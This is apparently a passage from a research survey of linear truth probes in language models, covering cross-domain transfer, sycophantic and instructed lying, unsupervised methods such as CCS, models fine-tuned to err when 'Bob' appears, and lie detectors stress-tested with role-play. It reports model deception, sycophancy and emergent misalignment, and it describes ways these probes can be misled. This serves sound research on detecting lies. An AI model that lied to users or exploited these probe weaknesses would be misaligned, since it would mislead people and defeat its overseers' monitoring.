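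cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here w_A is the direction of a probe trained on one dataset, and w_B is the direction of a probe trained on the dataset used for testing. Suppose the two directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the two entries of the activations are uncorrelated, with variances of 100 and 1. The numerator of the ordinary cosine is 1 − 1 = 0, so the directions are at right angles. In the weighted version, the numerator is 100 − 1 = 99 and each square root in the denominator is √101, which gives 99/101 ≈ 0.98. The weighted cosine is high because both probes' scores depend almost entirely on the first entry, so the opposite signs on the second have little effect.

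If the second direction were (−1, 1), the ordinary cosine would still be 0, but the weighted cosine would be −0.98. Two probes at right angles can therefore rank examples in nearly opposite orders, which could explain the HaluEval result.

Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is less surprising given that the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the probe trained on the test dataset is almost perfect, another probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores must also do well.

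The measure is little use for predicting transfer in advance, because it needs activations from the test data and a probe trained on labelled examples of the same kind. Anyone with those labels can compute the AUROC directly. The measure does show that a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence for separate notions of truth. The weak transfer that Orgad, Azizian and their colleagues measured still needs explaining.

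### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues suspected that both sides were partly right. They proposed that a model has some directions that track truth in every domain, some that track it in only one, and others in between. A probe trained on one domain would pick up a mixture of these. They call this the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis and tested it mainly on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B.

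They began with five kinds of truth:

- Definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides".
- Empirical, such as the boiling point of water at sea level.
- Logical, such as a valid chain of implications.
- Fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor".
- Ethical, where the model judges whether a described action is wrong.

For the first four datasets, a language model wrote true statements and then made false versions by inserting "not", changing a quantity or substituting wrong information. Each of these datasets therefore mixes negation with other ways of making a statement false.

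Another dataset covers sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice science questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. If the model abandoned its original answer for the user's, they counted the new answer as a lie. In the matching honest case, the same user favoured the model's original answer and the model kept it.

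Some of these changed answers may not be lies, because an unsure model might reasonably defer to a professor of physics. The model did change its answer more often when it was less confident. Restricting the dataset to confident answers, or to questions the model had originally answered correctly, gave similar results, which weakens the objection but does not rule it out.

In Ying and colleagues' last dataset, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, and a true or false statement follows. The user now expects falsehoods, so the researchers count the true statements as lies. They call this expectation-inverted lying.

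Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four; for example, the AUROC from definitional to empirical statements was 0.99. On both kinds of lying, these probes scored only about 0.55. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored even lower on the five kinds of truth, at about 0.28. Ying and colleagues chose the layer and fitting method by how well probes transferred among the five, which may inflate those results a little, but the contrast with lying is too large for that to matter.

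A score of 0.55 on expectation-inverted lying is odd because false statements are labeled honest there, so a probe that tracked only literal truth should score close to 0. Either the instruction to pretend weakens the truth signal, or the probes mix truth with something else, such as how well a statement fits its context.

One probe trained on all the domains performed about as well on each domain as the best probe trained on a single domain. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that general truth directions exist. Yet the joint probe cannot be detecting literal truth alone, because it has to score true statements high in ordinary contexts and low after the instruction to pretend. It might detect whether a statement fits what the listener expects, or it might combine several unrelated features.

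### The effect of post-training

The distance between sycophantic lying and other falsehoods varies by model. Ying and colleagues compared base models, which continue a text, with post-trained versions, which had been trained further to act as assistants. They trained probes on the four kinds of truth other than ethical truth and tested them on sycophantic lying.

| Model | AUROC in the base model | AUROC after post-training |
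|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The directions for sycophantic lying and for the other kinds of truth were also more similar in the base models than in the post-trained ones. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic. The comparison shows that the two changes occur together, but not that one causes the other. In the two Qwen models, the effect appeared only when they penalised large weights more strongly when fitting the probes. A probe's transfer score on a base model may therefore not hold for the assistant built from it.

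### Removing directions one at a time

If directions of different generality coexist, removing the general ones should leave the specific ones behind. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains and deleted its direction w from every activation:

x′ = x − (w·x / |w|²) w

After a probe's direction is removed from the activations, a new probe trained on them has to find a different one, and repeating this gives a series of directions at right angles to one another. The first direction separated true from false with an accuracy of at least 0.85 in every domain, and several later ones also worked across domains.

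Ying and colleagues then removed these directions, along with others that only some domains shared, and trained probes on single domains again. The new probes were still accurate on their own domain but close to chance on most others. They may have picked up domain-specific truth directions, but probes that picked up quirks of a single dataset would produce the same results. A language model wrote most of the statements, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that it may have introduced such quirks.

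Ying and colleagues also used LEACE, a method that removes all the information a linear probe could use to recognise one chosen kind of truth. Probes for the other kinds remained perfect on their own domains but failed on some domains they had previously transferred to. The failures depended on both the training domain and the kind of truth removed. They fitted a model of shared directions to this pattern and found that most of the sharing was among groups of three to six domains, with little common to all or unique to one. These overlaps are better evidence for a spectrum than the domain-specific probes alone, because quirks of a single dataset would not produce them.

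### Existence, discovery and use

The dispute mixes three separate claims: that a general truth direction exists, that a probe trained on narrow data finds it, and that the model uses it.

A universal truth direction can easily exist if "universal" means only that one linear probe works on every known task. Suppose that truth changes the first entry of the activations by +1 or −1 in arithmetic and the second entry by +1 or −1 in trivia, and that the other entry stays near zero in each case. The two truth directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are orthogonal, so each task's probe is useless on the other task, but a probe with the direction (1, 1) works on both. With k unrelated tasks, a probe along the sum of their directions separates true from false on each task with 1/√k of the margin of that task's own probe. This may still be enough if the original margins are wide.

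Azizian and colleagues found something close to this. A single probe trained on all seven datasets did almost as well as seven separate ones, and adding the weights of the separate probes worked about as well. The more demanding test is to leave the target task out of joint training, because a sum of unrelated directions should not help on a task that did not contribute to it.

| Study | Joint training data | Target task included? | Result on the target task |
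|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 41 datasets | No | Accuracy rises from 54% to 69% (logistic regression) |
| Cho and colleagues | Three datasets | No | AUROC rises from 0.39–0.66 to 0.73–0.91 in five models |
| Azizian and colleagues | Six datasets | No | Well below a probe trained on the target |
| Azizian and colleagues | Seven datasets | Yes | Slightly below a probe trained on the target |
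| Ying and colleagues | All domains | Yes | About equal to the best individual probe |

The gains that Cho and colleagues report are good evidence for a shared signal, because training on three datasets improved performance on a fourth. In Mistral-7B, the average AUROC rose from 0.39 to 0.81. The five models with larger gains were all instruction-tuned and had at least a billion parameters. Three smaller GPT-2 base models gained at most 0.05, so either size or instruction tuning could explain the difference. Cho and colleagues excluded HaluEval, the dataset where transfer had failed most badly, from these averages because of its different structure.

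A probe trained on narrow data usually finds only part of the shared signal, so its failure to transfer to another dataset does not show that no general direction exists, as Ying and colleagues point out. Training on several datasets together can help find that direction, but their results on lying suggest that even a broadly trained probe may miss a new kind of falsehood. They recommend training on the most varied data available without assuming that it covers everything.

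The evidence on whether models use a general truth direction is mixed. Ying and colleagues steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 while it compared correct and incorrect answers to 1,024 factual questions, and measured the change in log P(correct) − log P(incorrect). Steering along domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increases the odds of the correct answer over the incorrect one by about 5%. Steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduces those odds by about 7%.

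These effects are small, and the test used only factual questions, which suits directions from factual domains. The general direction also had to cover sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. Ying and colleagues consider the possible explanation that the general direction is a sum of specific ones and only the specific ones influence the model's answers. Even if so, the general direction could still be useful for monitoring.

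Cho and colleagues found a clearer effect within a single domain. Steering Qwen2-7B one way along its TruthfulQA direction lowered the error rate on held-out TruthfulQA questions from 56% to 52%, and steering it the other way raised it to 61%. Steering along random directions changed it by less than one percentage point. They did not test whether the TruthfulQA direction affects answers on other datasets. Marks and Tegmark did find an effect across topics. Directions from statements about cities changed the model's verdicts on Spanish vocabulary. Models may therefore use one direction for several kinds of simple factual statement, even if they do not use one broad enough to include sycophancy.

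## Truth probes under harder tasks, rewording and longer conversations

A truth probe can also fail on the same subject matter when a statement takes more steps to check, uses unusual wording, or is followed by more conversation. The model may have computed whether the statement is true but represented the result along a direction that the probe doesn't read. Or it may not have computed this at the layer and token where the probe reads.

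Researchers can tell these apart by training a new probe on the changed statements, at the same layer and token. If the new probe works, the information was there and the old probe missed it. If the new probe also fails, the model may not have computed the answer, or it may have stored the answer at another token or in a form that no linear probe can read.

### More steps within one subject

Poulis and colleagues traced the reversal on negated statements to early layers, then compared tasks that need different numbers of steps. Their factual tasks all use the same knowledge of where cities are, so a model that can do the easy ones has the facts it needs for the hard ones.

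| Task | Example (some shortened) |
|---|---|
| One fact | Paris is in France. |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
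| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

The false sums miss the right answer by no more than 10, which prevents the model from rejecting them on size alone.

At layer 25 of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on single facts transferred well to pairs of facts and two-city counts, but poorly to five-city counts. A probe trained on two-city counts also did poorly on five-city counts, with an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city counts.

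The two-city task can be solved without counting. The example in the table is true if both cities are in France, which is the same check as for a pair of facts. This shortcut stops working with three cities, where even probes trained on the task itself drop from about 1.0 to about 0.8. Lengthening the list to five cities changes little.

The fall from about 1.0 to 0.57 therefore seems to have two parts. Training the probe on the right task recovers about 0.25, so the two-city probe missed information that was present. The other 0.18 remains, which suggests that the model has only partly worked out the answer by that point. Poulis and colleagues stress the first part and argue that the probe doesn't fail to transfer because the model can't do the task.

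Their argument is weaker for arithmetic. Probes trained on sums with one operation did worse on sums with two and worse still on sums with three. A probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. Training on the harder task may not help much here. When the prompt included a question about whether the sum was correct, even a probe trained on three-operation sums scored only 0.59. The model has to judge these sums without writing down intermediate results, so it may well not have computed the answer. Poulis and colleagues didn't record whether the model could judge the sums when asked, which would have helped settle this.

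Simple sums and simple facts seem to share a truth direction. The probe trained on one-operation sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on plain, negated and paired city facts. At least for these tasks, the number of steps matters more than the subject. This may help explain why Bao and colleagues found weaker transfer to exam and trivia questions, despite a high degree of generalisation overall. Those questions also cover more subjects and are sometimes ambiguous, so difficulty is only one possible explanation.

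*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, however, reports that probes in middle layers generalised well from easy examples to hard ones. This is compatible with the city-counting result if the hard examples in that study needed much the same computation as the easy ones, whereas a five-city count needs a step that a two-city count does not.

Poulis and colleagues found low transfer to the harder factual tasks in all four of their models, none of which is large. The harder statements are also longer, so length could explain some of the effect. However, scores were barely lower for lists of five cities than for lists of three, which is some evidence against that explanation.

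### Asking the model to judge the statement

Poulis and colleagues also put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, then trained probes on the activation at the final colon. For simple facts, these probes' directions were almost at right angles to those learned from bare statements. Probes trained on bare facts also performed much worse at some layers when tested on the same facts inside the question. A developer who trains a probe on bare statements therefore can't assume that it will work when a user asks the model to check a statement.

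But the question improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. For probes trained on one-operation sums, the average AUROC on the simple factual tasks rose from 0.96 to 1.0. Probes trained on two-operation sums transferred weakly without the question but scored 0.96 with it.

Control prompts help show what caused these changes. Replacing the colon with a full stop made little difference. Keeping the question but dropping "Answer" gave directions close to those from bare statements, so the question alone wasn't enough. When "Answer:" followed a statement that began with an unrelated phrase ("Green table running bright."), the directions shifted somewhat, but transfer between tasks was about the same as for bare statements. The improvement apparently depends on the request to judge, which the model may act on only once it reaches the cue to answer.

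At that cue, the model has to be ready to reply yes or no, so the probe may be detecting the model's upcoming reply, which would look alike for sums and facts. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the model's replies, so this explanation is untested.

The effect also varies between model families. In Google's Gemma models, the question improved transfer to simple facts mainly from counting tasks rather than from arithmetic. The question didn't fix transfer to the harder factual tasks in any of the models. This is what one would expect if the question gets the model to output a judgement it can already make, but doesn't enable it to count.

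### Rewording and the model's own answers

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether probes can still separate true statements from false ones when the statements look unusual. They added typos and stray punctuation, negated the statements, reordered the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"), and machine-translated the statements into French and Spanish. They trained and tested new probes on each altered version, so a lower score means that true and false statements became harder to separate, not just that a probe trained on the original statements failed to transfer.

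They used perplexity to measure how unusual the altered statements were for each model. For a text of N tokens, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

where P is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the earlier ones. If every token had a probability of one tenth, the perplexity would be 10. Haller and colleagues fitted a line through the AUROC scores of the different versions, plotted against average perplexity. A negative slope means that truth becomes harder to read as the text becomes more unusual.

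They did the same for the model's own answers. They showed the model six solved examples, asked whether a new statement was correct, and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies. The table gives some of the slopes for simple true and false statements.

| Model | Linear probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | about −0.45 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | −0.98 | −0.37 |
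| OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters | −0.69 | −0.70 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 0.00 | −0.08 |

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, both the probe and the model's answers started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, and both got worse as perplexity rose. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the scores fell at least as steeply for questions the model had answered correctly in their original form as for the whole set.

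The slopes don't show how many points of AUROC were lost. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor is a correlation and can't be below −1, and one of theirs is −5.30. Comparing the two columns for the same model is safer, because both use the same perplexities. A slope near zero is also ambiguous, because the score may have held steady or may have started too low to fall far. Haller and colleagues excluded their smallest Llama model from the comparison of sizes for this reason.

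In the 70-billion-parameter model, the answers held up much better than the linear probe, so the model could apparently still judge many altered statements that the retrained probe had trouble with. This is possible because the probe reads the last token of the statement, while the model can use further layers of computation at the tokens of the question that follows. Haller and colleagues conclude that the knowledge itself is brittle, but for this model it seems more likely that the judgement was often not yet available at the token they probed.

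Negation had the opposite effect. It didn't hurt the retrained probes in the 8-billion-parameter model, but it noticeably lowered the score of the model's own answers. The failure Levinstein and Herrmann found therefore seems to come from the trained classifier, as Haller and colleagues also conclude. The result also means a probe can read a distinction that the model doesn't use well when it answers.

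Translation reduced the probes' scores without measurably raising perplexity, so unusual text can't be the whole explanation. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) proposes a way to find where the information gets lost. It trains a separate probe for each language and compares the probe's accuracy with that of the model's own answers. Suppose the probe gets 95% right in English and the model 90%, while in another language they get 85% and 65%. The gap grows from 5 points to 20, which suggests that the model has information in the second language that doesn't reach its answers. The 10-point fall in the probe's own score is a separate loss, which occurs before the model answers.

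Transfer was much worse in a direct test on ordinary paraphrases. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) examines models fine-tuned on wrong answers. An honesty direction learned from TruthfulQA questions had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original wording but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases. Each test used just 106 questions, so many of the paraphrase scores are hard to distinguish from guessing.

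Oddly, though, the amount of rewording made almost no difference. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing individual words gave 0.529, changing the sentence structure gave 0.530, and translating the question into another language and back gave 0.524. If the direction depended on the wording, milder changes should have done less damage. It may have depended on something that all the paraphrased sets lacked, such as peculiarities of the original dataset.

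### Conversations that continue after a lie

In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) put the same 5,202 true and false statements, covering six topics, into short conversations in three formats. Each short conversation ended with the assistant making the statement, and longer versions added unrelated small talk after it. They call the false statements lies, but they wrote the conversations in advance, so the models weren't choosing to deceive anyone.

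One study trained linear probes on the final token in two instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 and Ministral, and always tested them on a topic left out of training. Probes trained on bare statements worked quite well on short conversations that ended with a lie, but very poorly when small talk followed the lie. Training on short conversations instead of bare statements didn't fix this, and neither did the probe that Bürger and colleagues had designed to handle negation.

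Ichmoukhamedov and Martens suggest that the small talk weakens the final token's attention to the lie. In these models, attention only brings in information from earlier tokens, so adding text at the end can't change the activations at the end of the lie. If a probe could detect the lie from those activations before the small talk was added, it still can afterwards, but the probe is now applied to a later token.

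To fix this, they ended every conversation with a fixed phrase asking the model to consider whether the conversation contains a lie. Probes trained on short conversations with this phrase transferred much better to long ones, but were slightly less accurate on some short formats. A control phrase asking the model to count letters also helped, though less, so part of the benefit comes from giving every conversation the same ending. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) likewise reports that adding a prompt about the task improves probes, especially on new kinds of data or with few training examples.

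A developer could add such a phrase to a copy of the conversation, so that it wouldn't affect the reply the user sees. But like the method of Bürger and colleagues, the probes rely on subtracting an average activation, here one for each format and topic, and someone monitoring a single conversation wouldn't know that average.

The alternative is to read more tokens. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tested probes for detecting conversations where a lot is at stake. Probes on the last token consistently did poorly, while those that averaged over all tokens, or learned how much weight to give each one, did best. Averaging suits a property of the whole conversation, but it could easily hide a single lie. If ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token conversation score 5 and the rest score 0, the average over the conversation is 0.05, whereas the highest average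 over any ten consecutive tokens is 5.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tests a design based on such moving averages and another found by AlphaEvolve, Google's automated system for improving programs. The AlphaEvolve design, trained only on short inputs, had a test error rate of 2.53%. A probe trained on long inputs had an error rate of 2.38%, but its training was 22 times as expensive. Neither this study nor the one on high-stakes conversations tested truth probes, but both suggest that a better choice of tokens can solve much of the problem with long inputs.

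*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information represented as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. The change mostly affects claims that the conversation is about, while the representation of generic facts stays the same. It appears across many layers, so choosing another layer is unlikely to help. Steering along the same direction can also have very different effects at different points in the conversation. A probe could therefore give a clear signal at every token and still reverse its classification of a claim whose truth hasn't changed, perhaps because the conversation has introduced a premise or role that the model now follows.

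## Whether a truth probe reads the model's belief or someone else's

"Paris is in France" is true, most people believe it, and an honest assistant will confirm it. The output of a probe trained on such statements could therefore track the truth, the model's belief, common opinion, or the answer the model is about to give. These can differ when a user is mistaken, a prompt assigns the model a character, or an instruction tells it to lie. Here, a model's "belief" means only the answer it gives consistently when the prompt doesn't push it towards another.

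### Searching for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find what a model knows without telling the probe which statements are true. They worried that on questions people can't reliably answer, labels would teach the probe human mistakes.

Their method is called contrast-consistent search, or CCS. They write out each yes-no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and record the activations for both versions. From each "Yes" activation they subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations, and they do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and training minimises the average of

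[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency condition, requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this by always giving 0.5, so the second term, the confidence condition, penalises the smaller of the two probabilities unless it is close to 0. With p⁺ = 0.9 for the statement and p⁻ = 0.2 for its negation, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25.

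Swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves the loss unchanged, so the method finds a direction but doesn't determine which end represents truth. Burns and colleagues reported whichever labelling was more accurate on each test set, so a completely reversed probe would have counted as a success.

Across ten datasets and five models, all from 2022 or earlier, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. To separate belief from output, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping the model would continue the pattern. This had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. This is some evidence, though from a single model, that the probe doesn't just detect the answer the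 model is about to give.

### Why consistency doesn't identify the model's belief

CCS relies on the assumption that few features other than truth are consistent across negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-no feature of the questions can give zero loss, just as truth can. If a feature h is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, a probe can output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is always 0.

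For example, suppose each question mentions what a character called Alice thinks. A probe that outputs 1 for whichever of the statement and its negation agrees with Alice, and 0 for the other, has a loss of exactly zero, but its output is Alice's opinion. Any other feature that flips between a statement and its negation also gives a loss of zero.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022. The probes were meant to sort film reviews into positive and negative, but each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the level expected from guessing, and many of the CCS probes predicted the added word perfectly. Since both versions of a question end with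 the same word, these probes must have responded to a combination, such as "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed".

The next experiment replaced the random word with Alice's opinion of the review and introduced her as an expert whom everyone copies. CCS and two other methods that use no labels predicted her opinion accurately but failed to classify the review itself. In an instruction-tuned model, a similarly clear result required repeating her opinion several times.

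In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic correctly, except that she always gave wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. It never stated her opinion on the question being asked. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights. The other methods that use no labels mostly gave the right answer.

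Farquhar and colleagues note that these probes might not represent Alice's opinion. When the prompt states her view, a probe could score perfectly by detecting whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", occurs twice. This explanation fits the third experiment less easily, because there the probe has no stated verdict to match.

Logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the model still represented the right answers, but the unlabelled methods had picked out something more prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the "Yes" or "No" itself, and that CCS then relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge.

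The proof doesn't depend on the model, so it still holds even though Chinchilla is long out of date. Farquhar and colleagues also expect methods that replace CCS to have the same problem, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many different people believe, and those beliefs are roughly consistent too. Adding more laws of logic to the loss would not stop a probe from finding the beliefs of a character who obeys those laws.

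*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) gives direct evidence that models represent other people's beliefs in this way. It uses short stories in which the main character may be wrong. Linear probes could read both what the character believed and what an all-knowing observer would believe, though the observer's view was generally easier to read. A researcher can use labels to choose which of the two a probe reads, provided that the training stories include characters who are wrong.

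### Models trained to err when a name appears

Labels can't show whether a probe has learned the fact or the model's answer when the two agree throughout the training data. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested what a probe learns in that case. They fine-tuned eight models with up to 12 billion parameters on each of 12 tasks. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, a model given a "Bob" prompt learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

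A probe trained on Alice's questions could learn to predict either the correct answer or the answer the model will give, and these differ on Bob's questions. There, probes in the middle layers mostly still tracked the correct answer, whereas probes in later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend the earliest layer that achieves at least 95% of the best layer's margin over an AUROC of 0.5 on the training distribution. Poulis and colleagues found the reversal on negated statements in the early layers, so both results support using the middle layers.

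Mallen and colleagues compared probes by how much of a gap in AUROC each one closed. The bottom of the gap is the AUROC of a late-layer probe that has learned Bob's mistakes, and the top is the AUROC of a late-layer probe that has learned the truth from Alice's questions. Logistic regression on pairs of "true" and "false" versions closed 89% of the gap. In a harder test, they trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest ones.

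| Probe | Training questions | Share of the gap closed on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs | Alice's easy ones | 75% |
| Difference of means on pairs | Alice's easy ones | 72% |
| Difference of means | Alice's easy ones | 69% |
| Logistic regression | Alice's easy ones | 68% |
| CCS | Alice's easy ones | 54% |
| CCS | All, including Bob's | 15% |

The best probe had an AUROC of 0.79, in a gap that ran from 0.53 to 0.87. The last row shows that CCS did much worse when its training data included questions nobody can answer. This weakens the case for unlabelled methods, whose main attraction is that researchers can train them on such questions. Varying the style of the prompts for one model, Mistral 7B, also cut the share of the gap that CCS closed from 67% to about zero, while the ordinary labelled probes did at least as well as before.

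These results are encouraging for labelled probes, but the models were an easy case because they had learned most of the facts before they were fine-tuned on Bob's mistakes, and the fine-tuning changed few weights. When Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, the share of the gap that the best method closed fell from 76% to 69%. A model that had learned to make mistakes over a long period of training might not represent the truth so separately from its errors.

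### Premises and disagreeing users

Unlike a name that switches the model's answers, most contexts carry some information about the question, which a sensible reader would take into account. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tests how earlier sentences affect a probe's output on a later one. In one example, the question is whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. The premises state that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there, and the probe is then applied to one of the answers.

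A logistic regression probe trained on Llama 2 7B with no premises in its examples gave answers to new questions, also without premises, an average probability of 0.50. With premises added, the average was 0.78 for answers they support and 0.24 for answers they contradict. A probe can therefore respond to evidence in the prompt even if its training examples contained none.

However, the probe also responded to irrelevant text. Replacing a premise with random characters shifted the probe's output about as much as the real premise did, and an unrelated premise shifted it about 90% as much. These figures ignore the direction of the shift, so the real premises may still have had a more consistent effect. Training the probe on examples with premises reduced both effects to between 50% and 60% of the real premise's effect, which is still large for irrelevant text.

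Schouten and colleagues then labelled the premises "incorrect". The label should change nothing if the model relied on its own knowledge of New York. If the model accepted what the prompt said, the premises should stop supporting the answer or even count against it. The average for supported answers fell from 0.78 to 0.59, which removes about two thirds of the premises' effect, so the probe mostly tracked what the prompt asserted. In the later layers of another model, OLMo 7B, instruction tuning strengthened this tendency.

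The context also seems to act through the directions the probes find. When Schouten and colleagues pushed the activations of a premise towards "false" in Llama 2 13B, the probability of answers the premise supported fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of answers it contradicted rose. They measured these probabilities with the same direction they had pushed along, so the result shows that representing a premise as true or false affects how the model represents later sentences, but not that the model's own answers would change.

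These models are all older and fairly small, and the experiments put the context before the model's answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) instead trains a probe on the model's first answer, then applies it unchanged after the user replies and for the rest of the conversation. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output moved with whichever answer the model kept. The model may have changed its belief, or the probe may have been reading the answer the model was committed to all along. Such a probe might not distinguish a model that the user has persuaded from one that has merely given in.

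### Orders to lie

An instruction to lie should separate a model's belief from its output more sharply than a persistent user does. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label statements "True" or "False" under a neutral instruction, an instruction to be honest, and an instruction to deceive by answering incorrectly. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B labeled 97% of plain statements correctly under the honest instruction and 10% under the deceptive one.

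Long and colleagues then trained separate probes for each instruction to predict the answer the model had been told to give. The probes were accurate under all three instructions. Accuracy peaked around layer 14 in the Llama model. They conclude that the model preserves the fact and that only later layers switch the answer.

The experiment can't show whether a probe reads the fact or the model's planned answer. Under the deceptive instruction, the required answer is always the opposite of the fact, so a probe could predict it equally well by reading the planned answer or by reading the fact and reversing the sign. A better test would be to train a probe under the honest instruction and apply it unchanged under the deceptive one. An AUROC near 1 for the fact would mean that the probe reads the fact, and one near 0 would mean that it reads the planned answer.

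Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Between layers 10 and 16, the average features under the deceptive instruction differed sharply from those under the honest one, while the honest and neutral averages stayed close together. Each average covers both true and false statements, so the difference probably reflects the instruction to lie rather than a change in how the model represents a particular fact. The difference could still help detect that someone has told a model to lie, but it may not reveal a lie the model tells without being instructed to.

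### Characters with false beliefs

Two studies in 2026 examined the question with larger models and more realistic role-play. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B play historical people such as Darwin. They applied truth probes to false claims that the person would have believed, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They scaled the probe scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

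Fine-tuning the model on answers in character made it claim the historical identity 98% of the time, but raised the probe's score for these falsehoods by only 0.05. A longer procedure that trains a character's outlook into the model raised it by 0.12. The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. The score for statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended false statements 56% of the time when challenged, compared with 14% after fine-tuning on answers in character. Some training therefore changes the representation that a truth probe reads, which the results with quirky models gave little reason to expect.

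The characters' beliefs did affect the probe's scores. When the model played a character, scores fell less for falsehoods the character would have believed than for matching falsehoods the character would have rejected. The falsehoods the character would have believed scored 0.43 after fine-tuning, which had raised their score by 0.05, so they started at about 0.38, well above the average for false statements. The probe may respond partly to how widely people have believed a claim.

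Sturgeon and colleagues mostly placed ready-made statements in the user's message. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues instead collected 8,916 answers that three models generated, either as the default assistant or as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the default assistant's belief, even when the character would sincerely believe it. They justify this on safety grounds, since the user receives the same falsehood either way.

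In this collection, the instruction alone reveals which answers are false, so a probe could succeed by detecting the role. To prevent this, von Klinski and colleagues also tested the probes with the assistant's true answer and the character's false answer each placed after the same instruction to play the character. Many of the eight linear probes from earlier work failed, especially in this second test.

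Three further datasets, each of which puts truth in conflict with something that usually accompanies it, helped to explain why. In the first, earlier examples reward wrong answers, which makes a false answer more probable than a true one. In the second, the model plays someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 and may or may not say so. In the third, only the false answer obeys a formatting instruction. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gives either "(13)" or "[11]". Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests, but a new linear probe passed all of them after training on elementary facts that included answers that conflicted with an instruction.

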